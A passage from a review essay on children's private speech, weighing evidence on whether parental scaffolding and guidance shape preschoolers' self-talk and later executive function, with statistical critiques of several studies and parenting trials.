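In Tlaxcala, the researchers found no correlation between this understanding and the degree of internalization, which they defined as the amount of task-relevant and whispered private speech per minute. They concluded that the measure reflects how children regulate what they are doing rather than how they handle perspectives. That seems right, since a child who mutters "purple, purple, purple" all the way to the pile would score high without expressing a second perspective. The result is therefore weak evidence against Fernyhough.

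But the muttering child is also a problem for the theory, because repeating a colour to remember it is useful private speech that isn't a dialogue. Fernyhough accepts, in his review with Alderson-Day, that some private speech is monologue. His account may therefore be better at explaining how children learn to question themselves than how they keep a colour in mind.

### Obeying a command and making a plan

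A child who follows an adult's guidance after the adult has gone may still not be fully directing himself. Díaz, Neal and Amaya-Williams (2012), in *The social origins of self-regulation*, describe development as a growing role for "self-formulated plans and goals". They distinguish self-regulation in this sense from self-control, by which they mean obeying a command that the child has taken over from someone else. Self-control usually has a broader meaning, which covers resisting any impulse.

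Suppose Leo's mother has told him to look at the other truck before placing each piece. If he has only taken over her command, he will look every time, even for the wheels and windows, which fit in only one place each. If he has made the plan his own, he will look only when it helps. Someone who heard only his private speech during the cargo squares couldn't tell which he had done, because he might say "look at the other truck" in both cases.

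The children whom Wertsch and colleagues filmed did look at the model more selectively, 1.81 times per cargo square and 0.44 times per piece of the truck itself. But their mothers also pointed to the model more than twice as often for the cargo as for the truck. The children may have been following a sensible plan of their own or one that came from their mothers. To find out, a researcher would have to watch the same children without their mothers, preferably with a new puzzle that required them to check the model at different moments.

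### Why the partner has to know more

A child who tries to put the window piece in the wrong place can tell it's wrong because it won't go in. But a red square fits perfectly in the purple space. A two-year-old who thinks a puzzle is finished when all the holes are full sees nothing wrong with that, and more practice alone would only make the child faster at filling holes. The mother knows that the finished puzzle has to match the model puzzle. On Wertsch's account, the partner has to be more capable because the child cannot yet apply this standard.

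She also has to break the standard into parts that the child can use. Saxe describes a project in Brooklyn in which children were shown Cookie Monsters on a board and had to fetch the same number of pennies from a pile about five feet away. Mothers tended to set a simpler goal after a failure and to move back toward the whole task after a success, much as the contingent shift rule prescribes. Children who hadn't counted properly on their own were likely to count with their mothers' help. A child could thus work on counting the Cookie Monsters while the mother kept in mind that the two numbers had to be equal.

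If an older brother who knows the answer puts in all the squares himself, Leo has no actions of his own to make sense of. Fernyhough's account instead requires a second perspective. A friend of Leo's age who says "It isn't finished!" provides one, whether or not the friend is right. Dialogue with an equal could therefore teach a child to question himself, but the two of them would need luck or a lot of arguing to arrive at the right standard.

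If children take the standard from their partner, they should also pick up its flaws. If a mother believes that only the colours of the pieces matter, and not their positions, her child should check the colours carefully and be content with a truck whose pieces are in the wrong places. A child who had worked out the task alone would have no particular tendency to make the mother's mistake.

### Other ways to explain the same speech

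Saxe asked what evidence would justify the claim that the mother's part in such a session causes the child's self-regulation. The claim is hard to justify because at least four other processes could explain why a mother asks good questions and her child asks similar ones when alone.

Copying is the simplest explanation for a child's repeating an adult's phrase. Children also repeat phrases from songs and television, and nobody thinks they use all of them to regulate themselves. To separate copying from internalization, a researcher could give the child a task that the phrase doesn't fit. A child who is only copying will say "the other truck" anyway or say nothing, while one who has taken over the checking will say something new, such as "look at the picture". The researcher should test more than once, because if Wertsch and Kazak are right about half-understood words, copying may be an early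 stage of internalization.

General language growth could also produce both halves of the pattern, because a child who talks well is easier to have a good conversation with and has more words for talking alone. One check is to compare children who started with equal language but whose parents guide them differently. A stronger test is whether children's speech to themselves matches their parents' guidance in content, since better language in general would not produce such a specific match. If guidance does become speech to oneself, mothers who ask a lot of checking questions should have children who make checking remarks, not just children who talk more.

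Parents and children also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to puzzles. An orderly, talkative mother may give orderly, talkative guidance and have a child with the same traits, partly through her genes. If researchers randomly assign children to unrelated tutors, and the children's later speech follows their tutor's style, family resemblance can't be the reason.

The last possibility is that Leo discovers for himself that looking at the model works, and only afterwards puts it into words. To distinguish this from internalization, researchers would have to film the same child over many sessions and record the order of events. If his mother's guidance is the source, Leo should first look when she prompts him, then prompt himself aloud, and finally look in silence. If he discovered it himself, he should look unprompted before he talks about it. Testing whether he does worse when prevented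 from speaking wouldn't settle the question, because speech could help him whether he learned it from his mother or came up with it himself.

One experiment could test several of these explanations together. Half the children, chosen at random, would have a tutor who asks "Does it match?" after each piece, and the other half would have one who asks "What's next?" before each piece. The tutors would talk equally often. A week later, the children would work alone on a new task with different materials. If they have internalized the tutor's questions, the first group should talk more about errors, after placing a piece, and the second more about what to do next, before picking one up. Random assignment would keep language and family traits from differing systematically between the groups, and children's own discoveries should not depend on which tutor they had. The new task makes copying less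 likely, but children could still repeat such general questions, so the researchers would also need to check whether the children fixed the errors they mentioned.

Even a clear result would show only that private speech can begin this way, not that most of it does at home. The same limit applies to studies in which adults teach children what to say to themselves. To find out how most private speech begins at home, researchers have to study parents with their own children, where all of these explanations can be true at once.

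## Whether better guidance predicts children's private speech

If guidance from adults turns into private speech, children who get better guidance should talk to themselves more usefully. Researchers have mostly tested this by filming a mother helping her child and then filming the child alone. To do this, they have to decide what counts as useful private speech. The amount is a poor measure, because a child who says nothing while facing a puzzle may have mastered it or may have given up.

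### Children talk most when a task is fairly hard

Behrend, Rosengren and Perlmutter (1989) watched children aged two to five solve puzzles, either alone or with a parent. *Private Speech on an Executive Task* (Fernyhough and Fradley, 2005) reports that the children's private speech peaked when a puzzle was at their level or slightly above it. Vygotsky's theory predicts this peak, because children don't need self-guidance for an easy puzzle, and talking doesn't help with one that is far too hard. But the puzzles differed in kind as well as in difficulty, so the researchers couldn't test statistically whether speech rose and then fell as difficulty increased.

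Fernyhough and Fradley avoided this problem by using the Tower of London, a planning test with pegs, whose puzzles look alike and differ only in how many moves they take. They gave 46 children aged five and six a set of four puzzles, which needed at least two, three, four and five moves, and another set a week later. An experimenter sat nearby and told the children they could talk aloud if they liked. Private speech rose and then fell as the puzzles got harder, and a curve this clear would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. However, speech to the experimenter followed the same curve, so the peak isn't unique to private speech.

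The researchers also recorded which children talked during each puzzle and which solved it in the fewest possible moves. This table shows the numbers of children in the first session, calculated from the researchers' percentages. It leaves out the few who talked only to the experimenter or about something else.

| Puzzle | Made task-relevant remarks to themselves | Of these, solved it | Said nothing | Of these, solved it |
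|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 12 | 8 (67%) | 31 | 30 (97%) |
| 3 moves | 26 | 20 (77%) | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| 4 moves | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| 5 moves | 25 | 12 (48%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |

The silent children did better on every puzzle. This doesn't mean that talking gets in the way, because children who are struggling have more reason to talk, and children who take longer have more time to talk. Nor does silence always mean that a child knows what to do. Nearly all the silent children knew what to do on the two-move puzzle, but 8 of the 20 failed on the five-move puzzle.

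Private speech looks more helpful when children are compared over the whole session. After Fernyhough and Fradley adjusted for age and for how much each child talked to the experimenter, children who made more audible task-relevant remarks per minute finished sooner (a correlation of −.38 with total time). Children who whispered and muttered more scored higher for correct solutions (a correlation of .34).

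The link with time may be partly an artefact of measuring speech per minute. Suppose two children each make ten remarks, and one finishes in two minutes and the other in four. The faster child makes five remarks a minute and the slower child two and a half, even if the remarks helped neither of them. The link between whispering and correct solutions doesn't have this flaw. But neither kind of speech predicted how well the children did a week later, and when the researchers analysed each level of difficulty separately, they found no reliable link between speech and speed.

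Private speech varies with practice as well as difficulty. *Talking through transitions* followed 13 children aged four and five as they worked on a planning task over six sessions. Seven of them had a sharp change in performance from one session to the next, and sudden improvements went with more on-task private speech. Liang, Tay and Dennis describe the usual pattern as a surge of talk during the early struggle with a task and a decline as the person becomes proficient.

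This makes it hard to predict whether good guidance should increase or reduce private speech. If guidance makes a child better at puzzles, the child should talk less during a puzzle that was already easy, but more during one that was far too hard before and that the child can now manage. Two researchers could therefore find opposite effects of the same guidance because one chose a harder puzzle.

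Private speech also varies a lot from day to day. In Fernyhough and Fradley's study, the correlation between a child's rates in the two sessions was .55 for audible task-relevant speech and only .10 for whispering and muttering. This instability weakens the correlations that researchers observe. If the true correlation between guidance and a child's usual private speech were .40, and researchers measured guidance perfectly, they would expect to observe about .40 × √.55 = .30 for audible speech and .40 × √.10 = .13 for whispering. Many researchers treat whispering as the more advanced form, so a single session may be a poor measure of the outcome that interests them most.

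### What children say just after an adult has helped

In *The Social Nature of Private Speech of Preschoolers During Problem Solving*, Goudena (1987) experimentally varied whether an adult collaborated with children before they solved a problem. The adult then stayed in the room but took no active part while the children, twenty-two four-year-olds, worked on the problem. The children produced more private speech after time with a collaborative adult, but the amount had no reliable relationship with how well they did.

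Goudena attributed the difference to private speech being both a reaction to the task and an indirect appeal to anyone who might help, rather than to internalization. A child has more reason to mutter "where does this one go?" near an adult who recently helped. The experiment could therefore be good evidence that adults affect how much children talk to themselves without showing that children internalize the adults' guidance.

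Replacing the adult with a stranger before the child starts work would help to separate these explanations. Children who were hoping for more help would then have no special reason to talk, while children who had taken over something from the collaboration should keep talking. Even so, the experiment compared help with no help, and an adult who won't collaborate is very different from a parent whose help is slightly ill-timed. We can therefore infer little from it about the difference between good and mediocre help.

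Winsler, Diaz and Montero (1997) looked more closely at the move from joint to solo work. They gave preschoolers a series of selective-attention items, and an experimenter talked the child through an item when the child needed help. The children talked to themselves more after successful help than after no help. After successful help, they were also more likely to get the next item right if they talked than if they stayed silent, but talking made no such difference when they had not been helped. Day (2014), in *Relations Between Parent Emotion Coaching and Children's Emotionality*, cites this result as evidence that scaffolding supports the more beneficial kinds of private speech.

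The adult guides, the child talks, and the child succeeds, which is the order Vygotsky's theory predicts. But the experimenter helped only when a child was in difficulty, so help came mostly on items the child found hard, and children talk more on hard items anyway. "Successful" help also came at moments when a child had just understood something, and that new understanding may have caused both the talk and the success, without the talk contributing to the success.

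Fernyhough and Fradley also object that Winsler's team classed everything the children said while working alone as private speech. Some of it may have been meant for the experimenter, especially if Goudena is right that children talk in the hope of getting help. A fairer test would be to decide by coin toss whether the child gets help after each mistake, and to apply the usual rules for telling private from social speech.

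### Mothers and their own children

Most of the other research compares mothers who already behave differently. Some researchers score what a mother does during a puzzle, and others classify mothers by the psychologist Diana Baumrind's three parenting styles. Authoritative parents are warm, responsive and encouraging. Authoritarian parents are strict and less warm, and permissive parents set few limits.

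Berk and Spuhl (1995) used both approaches. According to Day, they found that children of authoritative mothers used more beneficial private speech and did better on the task, while children of authoritarian mothers used less beneficial speech and did worse. However, Wall, Mulvihill and colleagues (2024), who ran the Brisbane Duplo study, add in *Maternal parenting style and self-regulatory private speech content use in preschool children* that the link between authoritative mothering and more internalized speech, such as muttering, appeared when the children were four but not when they were five.

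One possible explanation is that the children of less authoritative mothers had caught up by age five, in which case guidance affects when private speech goes quiet rather than whether it does. Another is that the link at four was partly chance. Finding out would require following the same children through both ages, ideally with tasks that were equally hard for them each time.

Researchers also use the word "control" in different senses. Wall and colleagues describe the mothers whose children have more sophisticated private speech as responsive and low in control, but Day defines authoritative parenting as high in both control and acceptance. Both can be true, because a mother may insist that her son finish his puzzle before lunch, which is control in Day's sense, without taking a piece out of his hand. Less mature private speech seems to go with control in which the mother runs the task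 for the child, especially if she is critical about it.

A 1992 study by Behrend, Rosengren and Perlmutter also linked parents' style of interaction with private speech, but it adds less to the case than its frequent citation suggests. Fernyhough and Fradley point out that the researchers put all private speech into one category, so chanting nonsense during the puzzle would have counted the same as planning each move.

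### When more task-relevant speech is not a good sign

Winsler, Diaz and colleagues (1999), in *Mother‐Child Interaction, Private Speech, and Task Performance in Preschool Children*, studied 40 preschoolers. Teachers rated some of them as impulsive, inattentive and hyperactive, and the others were a matched comparison group. Each child did a magnet-board puzzle once with their mother and once alone.

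Mothers of the children with behaviour problems directed them more, used more negative control and praised them less. They also showed less fading, meaning they were slower to take their hands off the puzzle as the session went on. Their children still used more task-relevant speech than the other children when working alone, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this kind of guidance held back private speech. They also did just as well on the puzzle and paid as much attention to it.

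Vygotsky's theory can explain this if the children were behind in internalizing their speech and still said aloud what the others could think silently. Within the group with behaviour problems, whispering and muttering was associated with better performance, which supports this explanation. But the theory can accommodate almost any result if plenty of audible task-relevant speech is treated as a sign of good guidance in one study and of delayed development in another. To test the theory, a researcher has to say beforehand which kind of speech should increase, at what age and on how hard a task.

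The two groups of children behaved and talked much alike while their mothers were helping them, so the more controlling mothers were probably not reacting to anything their children did that day. They may have been reacting to years of impulsive behaviour at home, in which case the children's self-regulation shaped the guidance.

Wall and colleagues cite a study in which typically developing children built a Lego construction with their mothers and then did an attention task alone. The mother's physical withdrawal during the Lego task was the strongest positive predictor of partly internalized private speech on the attention task. This is more persuasive than a link within one puzzle because the child was doing a new task. Wall and colleagues also cite a 2006 finding by Winsler and colleagues that authoritative mothers were more likely to let a child's private speech continue without reacting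 or stepping in.

That finding suggests a simpler way for mothers to affect private speech. A child can't easily talk himself through a puzzle while someone else is talking him through it, so mothers who step back may make room for private speech without supplying any of its content.

Park and Yoo (2005), in *The Relationship between 3- and 5-year-old children' private speech*, filmed 20 three-year-olds and 20 five-year-olds in Seoul with their mothers for 15 minutes, then filmed each child alone three to five days later. The delay makes it less likely that the children were simply echoing their mothers. At both ages, private speech was related to how much the mother regulated and controlled the child. It was also related to praise at age three and teaching at age five, and to the mother's physical withdrawal from the task.

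Park and Yoo's results don't show that younger children need praise and older ones need teaching. With only 20 children in a group, a correlation has to reach about .44 to be statistically significant. If praise had a correlation of .46 with speech at three and .42 at five, only the first would have been statistically significant. The study would have needed far more children to show that the two ages differed.

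### From toddlerhood to preschool

Following children over time avoids some of these difficulties, because what a child says at four can't have caused what the mother did two years earlier. Day and Smith recruited 140 mothers with children aged 30 to 36 months for *Maternal behaviors in toddlerhood as predictors of children's private speech in preschool* (2019), and 116 mother-child pairs came back about two and a half years later.

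At the first visit, the mothers and toddlers played together with toys. The researchers scored how sensitive each mother was to the child's requests and how directive she was in structuring the play. Science Trends' *The Balance Of Parenting* describes the second visit, when the children were four or five. The researchers locked some toys in a clear box, gave the child a ring of keys, none of which fitted, and left the room for four minutes.

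Children in this task have nobody to appeal to, so their speech is more plausibly private than speech beside a friendly experimenter. Day and Smith were most interested in what they called facilitative remarks, which were about opening the box but did not dwell on how hard it was, such as "try the little key".

Neither sensitivity nor directiveness predicted private speech on its own, but the two interacted. Among more sensitive mothers, those who were less directive had children who later made more facilitative remarks, but among less sensitive mothers directiveness made no clear difference. Day and Smith suggest that a mother who is attentive but constantly directs the play may leave the child few chances to practise directing it.

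The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. Day and Smith sorted speech into four kinds. If they tested sensitivity, directiveness and the combination against each kind, they ran 12 tests, and 12 independent tests have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result even if there are no real effects. In their favour, they expected the children of sensitive, undirective mothers to use more beneficial speech, though they apparently did not expect each quality to be unimportant by itself.

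The time gap also doesn't rule out some other explanations. A toddler who already talks well and persists at tasks may make it easier for his mother to relax, and the same child may talk sensibly to himself about keys at age four.

Day had earlier studied 156 preschoolers and their main caregivers for her dissertation. She watched the caregivers talk with the children about a time when the child had been upset, and scored how much they encouraged the child to express negative feelings. She reasoned that this emotion coaching resembles scaffolding, because a good coach follows the child's point of view and explains only as much as the child can take in. Emotion coaching did not predict how much unhelpful private speech the children used on a difficult cognitive task.

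This is a clear negative result from a larger sample than any of the others. But it is only weak evidence against Vygotsky, because a conversation about being upset gives a child few words for solving a puzzle. If children carry anything over from guidance into private speech, we would expect to hear it first on tasks like those the guidance covered.

### Forty-two correlations in Brisbane

Wall and colleagues studied the content of private speech in more detail than anyone before them. The 70 children did the Duplo task without help from their mothers. Each mother instead filled in a questionnaire about how often she did various things as a parent, which gave her a score for each of Baumrind's three parenting styles.

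Children whose mothers scored higher on authoritative parenting used more of what the researchers call forethought, both as a share of their speech (a rank correlation of .31) and per minute (.24). A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the mothers matches the order of the children. Squaring it gives a rough idea of how much of the variation the two orders share, here about 10 and 6 per cent. Forethought includes plans such as "time to do the roof", but also encouragement and enthusiasm such as "I love Duplo".

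Wall and colleagues compared 14 measures of speech with three parenting styles, and these two correlations were the only ones of the 42 to pass the usual .05 threshold. When there is no real relationship, a test at that threshold still has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. If none of the 42 relationships were real, we should therefore expect 42 × .05 = 2.1 significant results by luck alone, about as many as they found.

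If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least two significant results by luck would be 63 per cent. They were not independent, since the share of private speech is whatever the share of social speech leaves over, so the true chance is hard to work out. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. That would require a p-value below about .0012, and the smaller of the two here was .014. Counting only the 18 tests of forethought, performance and self-reflection, which were the point of the study, would still require a p-value below about .003.

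Both significant correlations are between forethought and authoritative parenting, and forethought was lower among children of more permissive mothers, though not quite significantly. This consistency makes the result a little more convincing than two unrelated significant correlations would be. But the share of forethought and its frequency come from the same remarks by the same children, so the two correlations are closer to one finding than to two. The correlation with frequency also depends on the researchers' adjustment for age and sex, without which it falls to .20 and is no longer significant.

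The questionnaire could also have hidden real relationships. Mothers may describe themselves as they would like to be, and these mothers rated their authoritative practices 4.18 out of 5 on average, with none below 3.32. The study therefore compared fairly authoritative mothers with very authoritative ones, mostly from well-off areas, and could hardly detect an effect of harsh or neglectful parenting. The items on permissive parenting had low internal consistency, so the results for that style are weak evidence for or against a relationship.

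### How far the results agree

Compared side by side, the studies look less consistent than Wall and colleagues suggest. They see a consensus that responsive mothers who exert little control have children with more sophisticated private speech.

| Study | Children | Guidance | Main result for private speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goudena | 22 | Collaborative or non-collaborative adult | More speech after collaboration |
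| Winsler, Diaz and Montero (1997) | Preschoolers | Experimenter's help with hard items | More speech after successful help |
| Berk and Spuhl (1995) | Aged four and five | Scaffolding and parenting style | More beneficial speech with authoritative mothers |
| Winsler and colleagues (1999) | 40 | Mother's behaviour during a puzzle | More audible task-relevant speech in the group with more controlling mothers |
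| Park and Yoo | 40 | Mother's behaviour during a task | Different links at three and five |
| Day | 156 | Talk about being upset | No link with unhelpful speech |
| Day and Smith | 116 | Mother's behaviour during free play | A link with low directiveness only if sensitivity was high |
| Wall and colleagues | 70 | Mother's questionnaire | A link with forethought only |

Several studies link children's task-relevant speech to guidance that is responsive and leaves the child in charge. Berk and Spuhl found this association, Day and Smith found it only under certain conditions, and Wall and colleagues found something similar for one kind of remark. The findings on mothers' withdrawal are also consistent with this association. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the agreement, although a link is easier to publish than the lack of one, and Day's negative result appeared in a dissertation.

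The studies agree much less on the details. Muttering was related to authoritative mothering among Berk and Spuhl's four-year-olds but not in the Brisbane study. Goudena's collaborative adult increased the total amount of speech, but in the Brisbane study the total was almost unrelated to any parenting style. The children with behaviour problems had mothers who were more controlling, yet they also used more audible task-relevant speech, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

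Averaging the studies' results across different measures of private speech would not give a meaningful answer, because each measure can have a different link with guidance. Suppose that Mia whispers "corner" twice and finishes her puzzle, while Ben gives himself ten loud, sensible instructions and finishes his. Ben has far more private speech, Mia's is more internalized, and everything both children say is relevant to the task. If Mia's mother guides her better than Ben's mother guides him, better guidance is linked with less private speech and more internalized speech, but has no link with how relevant the speech is.

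The measures of guidance differ just as much. A questionnaire covers months of family life, including bedtimes and tantrums, while a coder watching a mother and child do a puzzle sees only 15 minutes. A mother may be patient in general but impatient with puzzles. It would be reasonable to combine studies in which researchers watched mothers help with a problem and then counted the same kind of speech while children of about the same age worked alone on a similar problem. Very few studies fit that description, and they would still need to match how hard the task was for each child.

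### Which designs could show cause

Goudena's experiment comes closest to showing that an adult's behaviour changes private speech, but it had only 22 children. If they were split into two equal groups, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one and a quarter standard deviations. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 children per group. An adult also intervened in Winsler, Diaz and Montero's study, but which children got help depended on their mistakes.

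A simple addition to Smit and colleagues' study would have provided a much larger test of guidance and private speech than any described here. They could have given each of their 285 children a different puzzle a few days after the pyramid, with a stranger in the room, and coded what the child said. Slightly older children might suit this test better, because many three-year-olds made little use of the teaching.

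To test whether parents' guidance affects children's private speech, researchers would need to train randomly chosen parents to hold back and let their children direct more of the work. The untrained parents should spend as much time on puzzles with their children, or practice alone could explain any difference. If the children of trained parents later planned aloud more on hard tasks, or went quiet sooner on familiar ones, this would show that the guidance influenced the children's speech rather than the reverse.

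Researchers can also test whether children influence the guidance they get, by having mothers help children who are not their own. If mothers of impulsive children become less controlling with an easy-going child, and other mothers become more controlling with an impulsive one, then much of what these studies have measured as the quality of a mother's guidance is her response to the child she is helping.

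## Whether better guidance improves children's self-control

Parents who guide their children well tend to have children with slightly better self-control. Many studies have reported this link, but few have recorded what the children said to themselves, which is the middle step in Vygotsky's account. Most of the evidence therefore covers only what an adult does with a child and how well the child can later wait, concentrate or follow an awkward rule.

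### A weak but consistent link

*Parental Behaviours Predicting Early Childhood Executive Functions* (2018), a meta-analysis by Valcan and colleagues, combined 42 studies of children up to age eight. Executive function correlated at .25 with positive parenting, such as warmth and sensitivity, and at −.22 with negative parenting, such as intrusiveness and detachment. It correlated at .20 with what they called cognitive parenting, which includes scaffolding, autonomy support and stimulating activities.

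Squaring the correlation of .20 gives .04, so differences in cognitive parenting account for about 4 per cent of the variation in children's executive function. Among 100 children whose parents give more of this support than the typical parent, about 56 would have better executive function than the typical child, compared with about 50 if there were no link. We can therefore predict very little about a particular child's executive function from how a parent helps with puzzles.

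The true link could be somewhat stronger, because researchers often see only a few minutes of a parent's help, and small children's test scores vary with tiredness and mood. But the link doesn't show that better help improves self-control. On average, about 13 months passed between measuring the parents and measuring the children, so a mother and child sharing a good mood that day can't explain it, but the children who did better may already have been easier to help.

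### Following the same children

Some researchers have tried to find out which part of a parent's behaviour matters. *Transactional Linkages Between Parenting Behaviors and Child Executive Functions and Self-Regulation* (Khurana, Leonard and colleagues, 2024) describes a Canadian study in which Bernier and colleagues (2010) compared mothers of 15-month-olds on sensitivity, autonomy support and "mind-mindedness", the habit of treating a baby as someone with thoughts and wishes. Only autonomy support predicted the children's executive function at 18 and 26 months, after the researchers adjusted for the mother's education and the child's general ability. In 78 mother-child pairs from the same sample, children whose mothers had given more autonomy support at 15 months also had better executive function at age three.

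This would suggest that letting a child take an active part in a task does more for executive function than warmth does, but in the meta-analysis warmth and sensitivity had, if anything, the slightly higher correlation. An overall rating of autonomy support also can't show which of a mother's actions helped, or whether they came before or after the child succeeded.

Hughes and Ensor (2009) followed 125 British children, many from low-income families. They scored how well parents scaffolded at age two, and tested the children's executive function at two and again at four. According to Devine, Bignardi and Hughes (2016), in *Executive Function Mediates the Relations between Parental Behaviors and Children's Early Academic Ability*, the study's link between parents' behaviour and children's executive function held after adjustment for the children's language and earlier executive function. That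 makes it harder to argue that the well-guided children were simply ahead from the start. But Hughes and Ensor also found lower executive function in children from chaotic homes, and a calm home could help both the parent's tutoring and the child's concentration.

Devine and his colleagues measured how closely parents followed the contingent shift rule. They filmed 117 parents helping their children, who were nearly four on average, with jigsaws for five minutes. The children then did tests such as the "silly game", in which they had to point to a sad face when they heard "happy" and a happy face when they heard "sad". About 13 months later, 103 of the pairs came back, and the children took reading and maths tests.

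Children's executive function statistically explained the link between contingent help and their reading and maths, while their general cognitive ability did not. If parents who gave contingent help just had brighter children, we would expect general ability to explain the link at least as well. However, four in five of these parents had a degree, so the study provides little evidence about families in which help with puzzles is rare.

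The most detailed study of contingent help is much smaller and looks at babies. Neale and Whitebread (2019), in *Maternal scaffolding during play with 12- to 24-month-old infants*, filmed 36 mothers playing with their children at 12, 18 and 24 months with a ring-stacking toy and, at the first visit, stacking cups as well. At 24 months, they tested each child's effortful control by asking the child to leave a piece of chocolate alone until a bell rang, and later not to peek at a present while the experimenter went to look for tape.

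Children whose mothers were more contingent at 12 months waited better a year later, with a correlation of .46. Neale and Whitebread had also tested the babies' control at 12 months, by checking whether they could reach for a spoon with the hand nearer its handle instead of the hand they preferred or had just used. Holding this early control constant reduced the correlation to .38, which was not quite statistically significant (p = .052). Contingency at 18 or 24 months was not significantly correlated with waiting. With only about 31 children, even the original .46 is compatible with a true correlation between about .13 and .70.

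The scoring may also have credited mothers with their children's skill. After a success, a mother counted as contingent if she gave the same amount of help or less. After a failure, she counted as contingent only if she gave more. A mother who never changed her level of help would therefore be scored as contingent after every success and no failures, so her score would equal her child's success rate. Contingency and children's success were in fact positively correlated at all three ages. But this can't fully explain why mothers' contingency predicted children's waiting, because the children's success rate predicted it much less well.

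### How children change the help they get

A child's self-control can also affect how the parent helps. Eisenberg and colleagues (2010) found that children's effortful control predicted how their mothers later taught them.

Neale and Whitebread looked at the order of events within each play session. At 12 and 18 months, children were more likely to succeed just after contingent help than after other help. This was not true at 24 months, perhaps because the toy had become too easy for help to matter. At every age, mothers were more likely to respond contingently after a success than after a failure. This difference is partly due to the scoring, which made it easier for a response to count as contingent after a success, but it also means that many mothers didn't add help when their children were stuck.

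Neale and Whitebread suggest that some parent-child pairs get into a feedback loop, in which well-fitted help leads to success, which makes such help easier to give. A child who struggles would get less useful help and fall further behind. If so, guidance does improve self-control, but the correlation between them overstates the effect because it also includes the child's influence on the parent.

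Separating the two directions requires measuring both parent and child several times. Khurana and colleagues did this with data from a large American study that ran from early childhood to adolescence. They tested whether a mother who is more encouraging than expected at one stage has a child with better self-control than expected at the next. Their statistical model sets aside lasting differences between families. If Rosa's mother is always more encouraging than Tom's, and Rosa always has better self-control, this doesn't count as evidence that encouragement works.

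By this stricter test, parenting and children's executive function each predicted later changes in the other. More autonomy support in early childhood predicted better working memory and inhibitory control (the ability to suppress a ready response) in middle childhood, while more hostility predicted worse inhibitory control. Young children with better inhibitory control had less hostile mothers in middle childhood, and children who regulated themselves better in middle childhood had more supportive mothers in adolescence. Parenting in middle childhood didn't predict further change in executive function by adolescence.

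These results count against the view that good guidance is only a reaction to an easy child. They don't prove that guidance improves self-control, because something else may affect both parent and child at the same time. If a father loses his job when his daughter is four, he may become harsher, and she may start sleeping badly and so find it harder to concentrate.

### Shared genes

Shared genes could also link parents' guidance with children's self-control, and their influence needn't be strong to produce a correlation as weak as .20. Suppose parents' own self-control correlates at .40 with how well they guide and, for purely genetic reasons, at .30 with their children's self-control. Guidance and children's self-control would then correlate at .40 × .30 = .12 even if guidance had no effect. These figures are invented, but neither is extreme, and the resulting .12 is more than half of the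 observed correlation.

A child's genes can also affect how her parents treat her. A girl born with an even temper may get warmer treatment because she is pleasant to be with. *Positive Parenting and Early Childhood Cognition* (2023), a review of experiments on parenting, cites research showing that children's genetic tendencies influence how warm their parents are. It also cites a finding that reading ability passes from parents to children mainly through genes and much less through the reading environment at home. Good readers tend to grow up in homes full of books, which could mislead people into thinking that the home environment matters more. Self-control may not follow the same pattern as reading, but a correlation between parenting and self-control could be misleading in the same way.

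Adoption studies can test whether the link is inherited, because adoptive parents don't pass their genes to the child. If adoptive parents who guide better still have children with better self-control, inheritance from those parents can't be the reason. Comparing identical twins is a stricter test. If a mother gives one twin more room to try things and that twin later has better self-control, neither genes nor anything else the twins share can explain the difference. But the twin who got more room may already have been calmer.

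Teachers provide a rougher comparison, since they too are usually unrelated to the children they teach. Koşkulu-Sancar, van de Weijer-Bergsma and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the role of parents and teachers in executive function development*, reviewed research on parents and teachers and found similar patterns for both. Children had better executive function if their teachers were supportive and stimulating, and worse if relations were negative. The reviewers reasonably infer that social interaction matters in addition to genes, but they had far fewer studies of teachers than of parents. Teachers also find it easier to like children who can sit still and listen, which could explain part of the association.

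### Experiments that changed what parents do

A randomized trial deals with all of these problems because chance decides which parents get training. *Positive Parenting and Early Childhood Cognition* combined trials of programmes that taught parents of children up to age six how to be more sensitive and responsive, or less harsh. The comparison families got no training or only the usual services. In 14 trials with 3,628 participants, the children of trained parents scored 0.07 standard deviations higher on executive function, but the difference was not statistically significant. If we picked one child at random from each group, the child with the trained parent would do better about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if training did nothing.

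The programmes improved other abilities more than executive function. Language improved by 0.25 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen child from the programme group would outscore one from the comparison group about 57 times in 100. General mental abilities improved by 0.46, or about 63 times in 100, though this figure may be too high because trials with a greater risk of bias reported larger gains. Still, the parents who took part seem to have changed in ways that helped their children, so it is unlikely that the result for executive function was weak because the programmes failed to change parents at all.

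The result may not contradict the correlational studies. If the entire correlation of .20 were causal, improving a parent's guidance by one standard deviation would raise the child's executive function by 0.20 standard deviations. But a few weeks of training rarely improve guidance that much. If a programme improved it by about a third of a standard deviation, we should expect the children to gain only 0.07 standard deviations, which is what the trials found.

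The trials can't confirm this either. The estimate of 0.07 isn't significant, so its margin of error is at least about 0.07, and the true average could be zero or 0.14. We can reject with some confidence the idea that typical parenting programmes greatly improve executive function. However, the average includes programmes that focused on affection or discipline and taught little scaffolding in Wood's sense.

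Bennett, Westrupp and colleagues (2024) report a trial called *smalltalk* in *An early parenting intervention focused on enriched parent–child interactions improves effortful control*. They also summarize three other trials that come closer to the kind of guidance Vygotsky described. Day, Paas and colleagues (2024) report another, very small trial in *Effect of the Partners in Play Intervention on Parents' Autonomy-Supportive Guiding Behaviour*.

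| Trial | Families | Help for the parents | Result for the children's self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play and Learning Strategies | 623 | 19 sessions at home, children aged three to five | Parents reported better effortful control |
| Family Check-Up | 731 | Yearly assessment and tailored help from age two | Indirect gain at five, through parents' structuring and scaffolding |
| Parents as Teachers | 248 | At least 10 home visits a year for two years or more, starting soon after birth | Little evidence of a gain at three |
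| *smalltalk* | 1,201 | Ten weekly playgroup sessions, with or without six home coaching visits | Indirect gain at seven and a half, only with coaching |
| Partners in Play | 21 | Four online sessions and four guided play sessions | Moderate gain, not statistically significant |

Play and Learning Strategies taught parents to scaffold, to let the child lead and to keep the child's attention on an activity. It also produced the most direct gain, but the parents who rated their children's effortful control had taken the course. After 19 sessions of learning to help a child concentrate, they may well notice concentration more often, or hope to see it.

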